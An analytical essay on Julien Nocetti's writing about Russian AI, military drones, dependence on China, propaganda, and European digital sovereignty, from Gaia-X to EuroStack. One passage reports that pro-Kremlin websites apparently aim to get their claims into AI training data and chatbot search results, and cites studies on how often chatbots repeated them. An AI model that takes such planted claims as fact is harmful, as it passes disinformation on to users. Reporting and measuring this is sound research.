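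The government wants these models to serve its foreign policy, as Nocetti predicted. The Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling* (2026) reports that a new law gives the state control over domestic models, and that Moscow hopes to sell the same arrangement abroad. Sberbank has offered its model to countries of the Global South. In *Artificial Intelligence, Technological Sovereignty, and Internet Control* (2026), Ryzhova and Nadibaidze see a contradiction in Russia seeking a leading role in setting global norms for AI while restricting language models from abroad. A government worried about depending on American companies may find a Russian model attractive, but it would still depend on a foreign supplier, and one with weaker hardware.

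### AI in the armed forces

Nocetti thought the defence ministry was the real centre of Russian AI. In 2015 it backed a plan to automate 30% of its military platforms by 2025. Its research money was modest. The Foundation for Advanced Research, Russia's counterpart to DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had about $60 million a year, or 2% of DARPA's budget. In 2018 the ministry opened Era, a research campus on the Black Sea, with almost 600 researchers and plans for 2,000. Nocetti doubted that Era would succeed, because partnerships between the state and business at Skolkovo, a civilian technology park near Moscow, had been disappointing.

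Nocetti also warned that Russian officials liked to display robots and autonomous weapons but had not necessarily shown that they worked. He distinguished automation, which lets a machine act with less human input, from AI, which helps it choose the best action. A remotely controlled tank, for example, is a robot but needs no AI.

The 30% target has been a poor guide to military strength. Nocetti's examples of Russian ambition included the T-14 Armata tank and the Su-57 fighter, both expensive and few in number, and the Armata has hardly appeared at the front. The war has favoured drones cheap enough to lose in large numbers. AI matters for these drones because jamming can cut the radio link to the pilot, and a drone that recognises its target can continue without the link.

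In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian attack drone, the V2U, that searches for and selects targets by itself. It reportedly runs on an American Nvidia processor inside a Chinese minicomputer. The source is Russia's enemy, but Bendett also says that Russia depends on Nvidia chips for its military AI, and Nadibaidze describes the same conflict between Russia's wish for independence and its need for foreign hardware. The drone supports Nocetti's argument about niches, because Russia could build it without a leading chip industry as long as it had a steady supply of small processors, which civilian companies buy in bulk and smugglers can carry.

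Russian command bodies now also have a recommendation system built on a language model, officials confirmed on 17 July 2026 at a meeting led by the defence minister, Andrei Belousov (Amoussou, 2026, *Face à l'Ukraine, la Russie mise sur l'intelligence artificielle*). Nocetti's warning about displays applies here too, since the announcement does not establish that the system gives good advice.

His recent work on the war is mainly about the companies supporting Ukraine. In his October 2026 interview with Politique étrangère, he recalled that Microsoft had detected and neutralised cyberattacks on Ukrainian networks from February 2022 and helped to move government data to its servers elsewhere in Europe. He concluded that states now depend on companies that can in practice veto military operations. Russia's dependence is different. Chip makers have little control over processors already smuggled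 into the country, though the Russian army cannot count on getting more.

### Growing dependence on China

In 2020 Nocetti thought Russia's partnership with China would relieve its isolation and create a new dependence. Huawei was the most important Chinese company involved. After the United States sanctioned Huawei in May 2019, the company bought facial recognition technology from the Russian company Vocord for $50 million and announced plans to build an "AI ecosystem" in Russia by 2025. It also agreed to start a cloud computing service with Sberbank, under a Sberbank brand that Nocetti called a ruse to avoid American sanctions.

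Russia and China also worked together on surveillance. The Russian company NtechLab developed a facial recognition camera with China's Dahua, and by January 2020 NtechLab had installed a network of 175,000 facial recognition cameras in Moscow. Nocetti wrote that part of the Russian elite envied Beijing's control over its population and assumed that its methods would work in Russia. The cameras have since spread, and World Finance reports that Yekaterinburg planned to add about 1,000 by the end of June 2026. Russia has probably come closest to its aims in domestic control, because this requires dependable cameras and access to records more than the best models.

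Nocetti expected Russia's relationship with China to grow more unequal for decades. Russia had no companies to match the Chinese giants, little venture capital and hardly any influence in the bodies that set technical standards. Russians he interviewed also complained that Chinese companies stole patents and hired away Russia's best specialists. Russian experts seemed to have ruled out sharing military AI. But officials saw China as less of a threat than the West, so he thought Huawei might well win the right to build Russia's 5G network.

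He was right about the dependence but less so about how it would develop. Huawei became more cautious after the invasion and, according to Russian press reports, cut back its business in Russia in 2022 to avoid further American sanctions. Russia now relies on China more for parts and for software that anyone can download. Yandex said in early 2025 that it had used a version of Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight model, as the starting point for training YandexGPT 5 Pro. The Ukrainian technology site dev.ua reported in June 2026 that Sberbank's managers had tried to buy Chinese chips for GigaChat during a visit by Putin to China. It added that any substitute has to compete with CUDA, the Nvidia software that most developers of language models use.

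Russia's need for chips gives China more power over it than Yandex's use of Qwen does. Yandex already has its copy of the model, but Sberbank needs new processors whenever it expands. Chinese suppliers have to weigh Russian orders against the risk of American sanctions.

### Information warfare and AI

Nocetti had studied Russian propaganda for years before he connected it with AI. In *Guerre de l'information* (2015), he found that heavy-handed Russian propaganda about Ukraine had influenced the international media less than one might expect and was damaging Russia's image. In *Dazed and Confused* (2019), he turned to Syria, where Russia had been fighting for Bashar al-Assad since 2015. He watched more than 40 hours of reports by the state broadcaster RT, its Arabic channel and the news programme *Vesti* from the first six months of the intervention.

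He concluded that these broadcasters tried to cast doubt on other accounts of events more than to establish a Russian one. After the chemical attack on Douma in April 2018, Russian outlets and social media accounts variously claimed that there had been no attack, that Westerners or the White Helmets, a Syrian rescue organisation, had staged it, and that Syria had no chemical weapons. The stories did not need to agree, because they only had to persuade people that nobody could know the truth.

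Nocetti wrote that this "undeniably weighed in on the outcome" of the war, but his evidence doesn't support so strong a claim. Forty hours of television show what Russia broadcast, not what viewers believed. Elsewhere in the brief he was more careful, calling Russian policy mostly reactive and opportunistic and saying that Russia's return to the region rested mainly on military power. Assad's fall in December 2024 supports this more careful view, since propaganda had not been able to save him. After their ally fell, Russia and Iran used information campaigns to make up for the defeat, according to the German Marshall Fund's *The Battle of the Narratives Around Syria*.

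*The Outsider* applies the same reasoning to AI. Russian operatives had succeeded through opportunism more than technical skill. They used ordinary digital services and noticed that tools for targeting advertisements could also serve politics. Drawing on his 2019 study, Nocetti wrote that AI would make disinformation more dynamic, blur what was authentic and make it harder to identify who was behind a campaign. He expected three changes:

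- Machine learning would make fake audio and video quick, cheap and easy to produce, which would suit agencies with little money.
- Software that reads emotion and language would make it easier to manipulate people and to get sensitive information out of them without hacking.
- Better distribution networks would let propagandists aim fakes at particular groups.

He did not expect Russia to invent any of this, only to adapt quickly to what others had invented.

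The first prediction has come true most clearly. Sopo Gelava, who studies disinformation at the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, told World Finance that AI had made Russian campaigns far easier to expand but had not revolutionised them. The grammatical mistakes that used to give them away are rarer, and translations suit local audiences better. Her lab found a network of TikTok accounts that used AI-generated content to attack Moldova's president and ruling party. The accounts had 158,556 followers and more than 26 million interactions, though these measures of reach are little evidence of whether anyone changed their mind.

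Russia has also become more patient in its targeting. Atlantico's *La guerre cognitive menée par la Russie contre l’Occident* (2026) discusses 73 Bloomberg-authenticated documents from a sanctioned Russian agency. The agency created false Wikipedia pages, used AI to keep them looking active and targeted French politicians.

Nocetti did not foresee that chatbots would become a target. A network of pro-Kremlin websites has published millions of articles that few people read. Researchers suspect that the network's real purpose is to get its claims into AI training data and into the search results that chatbots use to answer questions. NewsGuard, which rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time.

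Maxim Alyukov and colleagues disputed this later that year in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. In their smaller test of four chatbots, 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the network's sites. They thought the chatbots cited these sites mostly when asked about obscure subjects that reliable sources had not covered. Much of the difference is probably because NewsGuard asked about falsehoods it already knew the network had spread. If Alyukov and his colleagues are right, the method works mainly where others have left a gap, which is also how Nocetti described Russia's success on social media.

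## Can Europe reduce its dependence on foreign technology, in his view?

Nocetti thinks Europe can reduce its dependence on foreign technology, though not end it. Europe relies on foreign chips and software much as Russia does, but most of its suppliers come from an allied country. He advises Europeans to work out which foreign suppliers could do them serious harm and to address those risks first.

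### How Europeans noticed the problem

Nocetti (2021) took the phrase "digital colony" in the title *L'Europe reste-t-elle une « colonie numérique » des États-Unis ?* from a French Senate report of March 2013, in which Catherine Morin-Desailly warned that Europe could become one. Three months later, Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance began what was, by Nocetti's account, the first of three stages in which Europeans came to see how dependent they were. Several governments called for laws to protect Europe's technology, and the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, proposed a European internet that would follow the borders of the Schengen area.

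The second stage ran from 2016 to 2018. The European Commission brought competition cases against Apple and Google, and European politicians learned from them that they could make the platforms obey common rules. In March 2018, the Cambridge Analytica scandal showed how a political consultancy had exploited the Facebook data of millions of people. Nocetti connects the scandal with the Brexit campaign and the 2016 American election, but Britain's data regulator concluded in 2020 that the company had played no real part in the Brexit referendum.

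The third stage came with Covid-19. During the lockdowns of 2020, large platforms kept governments, companies and individuals connected, and Europeans saw how much of their daily life ran on American services. Nocetti adds that Donald Trump's hostility had already helped by giving European leaders a political reason to face their own weaknesses.

### Between Washington and Beijing

By 2021 Nocetti thought the question of who controls the internet had become too narrow. Europe now had to worry about the cloud (computing and storage rented over the internet), chips, 5G and AI, and in each it was exposed to the rivalry between the United States and China.

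Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominated the cloud. At a parliamentary hearing in March 2021, Nocetti said that 90% of the data Europe produces passes through American territory at some point (Assemblée nationale, *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Julien Nocetti*, 2021). He told the deputies that if they remembered one figure, it should be this one, but he gave no source for it.

Huawei offered 5G equipment that was ready to use but might pose security risks. In 2019 and 2020, American diplomats threatened Britain, Germany and France with reprisals if they allowed Huawei into their networks. Europe had its own suppliers, Nokia and Ericsson, but EU countries still made separate decisions about Huawei. Nocetti concluded that they had no common policy on China.

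He described Europe's loss of autonomy in chips as almost total, which is too strong. He named Infineon, NXP and STMicroelectronics as Europe's few large chip companies but left out ASML, the Dutch company that is the only maker of the machines used to print the most advanced chips. ASML's case still supports his wider argument, because even an indispensable company has not kept Europe out of the dispute between the US and China. Washington has pressed the Dutch government to restrict ASML's sales to China.

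He did not expect Joe Biden's presidency to change this. He told the deputies that the new administration would be more polite but would still press Europeans to follow its China policy.

### Too little money?

Nocetti doubted that EU funding would change much, because it went to many projects that competed with one another. This could stimulate research, he thought, but many of the results would never leave the laboratory. He supported the argument with comparisons that contain several errors:

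- Digital Europe, the EU programme for bringing digital technology to market, had €6.8 billion for 2021 to 2027. Nocetti makes this €800 million a year, the same as he says the American government spent on quantum computing alone. The correct figure is about €970 million.
- Horizon Europe, the main research programme, had €81.4 billion for the same period. That is €11.6 billion a year, not the €13.6 billion he gives.
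- He puts the research budget of Alphabet, Google's parent company, at €13.3 billion, which was several years out of date. Alphabet reported $27.6 billion for 2020, or about €24 billion.

On balance, the corrections strengthen his point. He has Horizon Europe and Alphabet spending about the same amount, but Alphabet was spending twice as much. Correcting his error about Digital Europe weakens his point, but that error is small.

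According to the minutes of an April 2022 seminar, Cevipof-OFCE's *La décolonisation numérique de l'Europe* (2022), Nocetti said that Horizon 2020, the EU's previous research programme, equalled 2% of Amazon's research spending. This cannot be right. Horizon 2020 had nearly €80 billion over seven years, so Amazon would have needed a research budget of more than €500 billion a year, which exceeds its total sales at the time. In 2021 he had used a similar percentage for the much smaller Digital Europe programme, so he or the note-taker probably confused the two programmes.

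He also left the largest sum out of his comparisons. He mentions at the start of his article that a fifth of the EU's €750 billion recovery plan would go to digital policy. That is €150 billion, more than 20 times the Digital Europe budget. Governments could spend this money on American software to digitise public services, so not all of it supported European suppliers, but the EU still had more money for digital policy than his figures suggest.

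### Gaia-X

Nocetti was also sceptical about Gaia-X, which 22 French and German companies had launched in 2019. Its founders wanted common standards, not a European rival to Amazon, so that customers could connect data and services from different European providers.

Nocetti explained a weakness in this plan. Services from different companies can work together only if they follow the same technical standards, and European cloud companies already relied heavily on Amazon's and Microsoft's. Gaia-X would therefore have to write European standards and then pay or persuade companies to adopt them. In 2021 it had neither defined those standards clearly nor won many users. It had also admitted Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Palantir, Huawei and Alibaba to its discussions, which gave them influence over a project meant to reduce dependence on them.

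Gaia-X has since produced specifications and labels for cloud services, but the market has changed little. The French cloud company Scaleway, a founding member, left in November 2021. According to SKEMA Publika's *Souveraineté technologique et cyber* (2026), the three big American companies hold two thirds of the European cloud market.

### The ethical "third way"

Europe has had more success in writing rules. Since 2018 its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied to companies anywhere in the world that target people in the EU and handle their data. Nocetti studied the politics of data that year in an Ifri report with Thomas Gomart and Clément Tonon, and drew on it in 2021 when he described the GDPR as partly an attempt to loosen American control. But he thought the EU's focus on privacy had let it avoid the harder questions of how to build a European data industry and how to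 connect personal data with security.

The CLOUD Act, which the US Congress passed two months before the GDPR took effect, lets American authorities demand data that American companies store abroad. Nocetti thought the law was less new than many Europeans believed, since it formalised an existing practice and helped judges get evidence in cross-border cases. But it could also force a company to break either American or European law.

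The EU hoped to repeat the GDPR's success with AI ethics. In his 2019 study of AI, Nocetti described this as a "third way" between self-regulation by American companies and authoritarian central control in China. He also reported hearing European experts in London complain that the agreement on ethics hid the fact that EU countries had not agreed on industrial policy, investment or training for AI.

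At that point he partly defended the EU, noting that 52 experts had drafted ethical rules for the Commission and that a determined commissioner, Margrethe Vestager, had taken charge of digital policy. By 2021 he was repeating the criticism but not the defence. He added that the Commission's draft AI law was vague about facial recognition, which weakened the EU's moral position. At the 2022 seminar he called the third way hypothetical. He said that Europe's rules made it something like a referee, and that referees do not win in international relations.

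### Surveillance equipment

Facial recognition was a good test of the third way because European cities were already buying it. In a 2019 study, Nocetti warned of three risks. Europe could come to depend on Chinese suppliers, which had "safe city" or "smart city" projects in German, Spanish, French, Italian and Serbian cities. The equipment was intrusive and likely to provoke resistance, as it had in London and San Francisco, and governments were installing it without a proper public debate. Europe would also send the world a contradictory message only a year after the GDPR.

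The EU's AI Act of 2024 addresses part of this by banning the police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions for serious crimes and threats. But it regulates how people use the equipment and does not stop a city from buying Chinese cameras, so the first risk remains.

### Choosing whom to depend on

Nocetti defines digital sovereignty as being able to "choose our interdependences". He rejects the idea that Europe could make everything itself, since even the United States relies on Taiwan to manufacture its chips. He made several recommendations at the 2021 Assemblée nationale hearing.

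He gave most weight to training experts, keeping them and attracting others from abroad, all of which he thought Europe had long underestimated. In his 2021 article, he wrote that Europe had more top AI scientists than any other region and more software developers than the United States. His source for both claims was a speech by the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, who had an interest in sounding confident. He also wrote that the value of European technology companies had quadrupled in five years. Nocetti (2023) repeated the sentence in *Souveraineté numérique* but changed five years to seven, so the later figure is not new evidence of growth.

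He also wanted Europe to concentrate on areas where it was already strong, such as cybersecurity and digital identity, and to help write the technical standards for them. He thought governments should protect the best companies in these fields from foreign buyers, but should not try to create a European Google, because every such attempt had failed. Instead, he wanted large industrial groups in defence, aerospace and rail to build up their own digital skills. He thought Europe should also have laws that reach beyond its borders, as the United States does.

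At the seminar a year later, he proposed ranking Europe's dependencies by how dangerous they are. He noted that the Nordic and Baltic countries already took this practical approach, while the French debate was obsessed with GAFAM (Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft). This is probably his most useful recommendation, because a government that can switch suppliers in a month has much less to fear than one that would need ten years. But he never drew up the ranking himself, and the minutes give only chips as an example of a critical dependency.

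### Sovereignty as foreign policy

In 2023 Nocetti edited *La souveraineté numérique*, an issue of the Annales des Mines journal *Enjeux numériques* on ten years of debate. By then he saw sovereignty as more than an industrial aim. In *La souveraineté numérique, un instrument de politique étrangère*, he argues that states had begun to use trade, finance and technology as weapons, and that economic sanctions, once a substitute for war, had become an extension of it. Sanctions had just cut Russia off from its foreign chip suppliers. A state that fears the same treatment will want suppliers it controls, and its digital policy becomes part of its foreign policy.

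States also use the idea of sovereignty to promote their own political model, as Russia has done at the United Nations since 1998. Before the EU banned the Russian broadcaster RT in March 2022, RT's French channel ran programmes on Europe's lack of digital sovereignty to stir up quarrels about the United States. Nocetti also noticed that American politicians had begun to talk about the Chinese app TikTok much as Europeans had long talked about American platforms.

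This gives Europe a problem that money alone will not solve, because a common foreign policy on technology requires EU countries to agree about the United States, and they do not. Some reject the idea of European "strategic autonomy", and its supporters disagree about what it means. At the 2021 hearing, Nocetti said that some partners regarded it as a French attempt to dominate the debate. He also criticised his own country, France, for holding grand technology conferences and not following them up. Foreign officials, he said, knew little about France's main initiative, the 2018 Paris Call on security in cyberspace.

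### Did France do this to itself?

Two entrepreneurs who wrote for the 2023 issue put more of the blame on France. In *Souveraineté numérique, une occasion manquée*, Krim (2023) recalls that France once built its own networks, satellites and undersea cables, as well as the Minitel, an online service that predated the web. He argues that French leaders failed to preserve this expertise. They broke up the telecoms industry, and the state and large companies handed software development to consultants. From 2013 governments encouraged start-ups to grow as fast as possible, which meant paying American companies for cloud services and advertising. In October 2022 France had 24 "unicorns", start-ups worth at least a billion dollars, but they made up only 1.5% of the total value of unicorns worldwide.

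Nocetti agrees that Europeans helped the American companies expand. But Krim's account of that history is a problem for Nocetti's proposal to rely on large industrial groups. According to Krim, many of France's largest listed companies moved important functions to American clouds, so the groups Nocetti wanted to lead the recovery were among the American companies' best customers.

Jean-Paul Smets, founder of the free-software company Nexedi, criticises government policy in the same Annales des Mines issue. In 2021 France adopted a "trusted cloud" strategy, which let French companies run Microsoft's or Google's technology under licence. Public bodies with sensitive data had to choose a service certified by the national cybersecurity agency. Smets checked the agency's list in July 2023 and found that all four certified infrastructure services ran on core software from the American companies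 VMware or Cisco.

Smets blames the certification rules. A supplier that uses free software, whose code anyone can inspect and modify, has to audit it line by line, while one that buys an American product can often rely on a contract. Only large companies can afford such audits. Smets says the policy, which some people had seen as disguised protectionism, had the opposite effect. Instead of certification, he would have suppliers answer detailed questions about risks, such as who holds the encryption keys and how quickly they repair faults, and let customers decide which risks to accept.

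Smets sells software that competes with the certified products, and his claim that American suppliers systematically build in secret access goes beyond his evidence. His count of the certified services is much harder to dismiss. It also shows a gap in Nocetti's definition, because France did choose its interdependence with American suppliers when it adopted the trusted cloud.

### EuroStack and the 2026 inquiry

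In 2026 the National Assembly opened a new inquiry into France's digital dependence, chaired by Philippe Latombe, who had questioned Nocetti five years earlier. The Assemblée nationale's *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de l'association Eurostack* (2026) records the evidence that EuroStack, an association of European technology companies, gave on 26 March. The economist Cristina Caffarra and Yann Lechelle, who used to run Scaleway, represented the association.

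They argued that Europe already has the suppliers it needs, but that these suppliers lack customers. Lechelle cited a study by the consultancy Asterès, which found that Europe spends €260 billion a year on foreign digital suppliers, about a third of it on cloud services. OVH, one of Europe's largest cloud companies, has sales of about €1 billion, so moving just 1% of the €260 billion to European companies would give them more than twice that in orders. EuroStack wants governments to start by buying European, and expects private companies, which account for 80% of demand, to follow.

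EuroStack's members would get these orders, so they have an obvious interest in the plan. Their diagnosis still fills a gap in Nocetti's, because he focuses mainly on research money, skills and standards and says little about who will buy the products. It also helps explain why Gaia-X achieved so little, since standards alone do not bring in customers.

Caffarra criticized regulation more harshly than Nocetti did. She called the idea of taming American platforms with economic rules a mirage, because court cases take years and the fines are too small to matter. The inquiry's rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, asked why, in that case, technology companies spend more on lobbying in Brussels than drug or car makers do. The lobbying suggests that the companies expect European rules to cost them money, but rules can do that without creating any European competitors. Lechelle said that the GDPR had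 forced even Meta to adapt, while small European companies found it harder to bear the cost. He admitted that he had no studies to support the claim about small companies.

Caffarra said that lobbyists use the word "protectionism" to caricature the French position, and that nobody was proposing to break with the United States. But Lechelle praised the American practice of reserving public contracts for small domestic companies as "intelligent protectionism", and wanted something similar for Europe. A general preference for European suppliers is protectionist in the ordinary sense, and taxpayers may pay more for worse products. Nocetti's approach is easier to defend because he wants targeted measures for critical dependencies and an economy that otherwise stays open. A government could then insist on a European supplier for hospital records, for instance, and buy its word processors anywhere.

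Lechelle also offered a way to start the ranking Nocetti had called for. He said catching up in chips would take 10 to 20 years, but customers own the chips they buy, whereas they rent cloud services, which the supplier can withdraw at any time. By this reasoning, Europe should replace its cloud suppliers first, even though its dependence on foreign chips seems deeper.

AI complicates this order, because developers need a constant supply of new chips. The leading models are American or Chinese. Europe's best-known developer is the French company Mistral, which Lechelle called an exception among European technology companies. In September 2025 ASML invested €1.3 billion in Mistral, the kind of link between established industry and new technology that Nocetti had recommended. Open-weight models also give European companies some independence from the models' makers, but not from Nvidia, because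 most of these models run on its processors. The EU's planned AI "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training models, would also need foreign processors, since Europe makes none comparable to Nvidia's.

Nocetti wrote in 2019 that Europe was running out of time to keep any technological autonomy in AI. Caffarra was just as impatient in 2026 and gave EuroStack two or three years to show that it could work.
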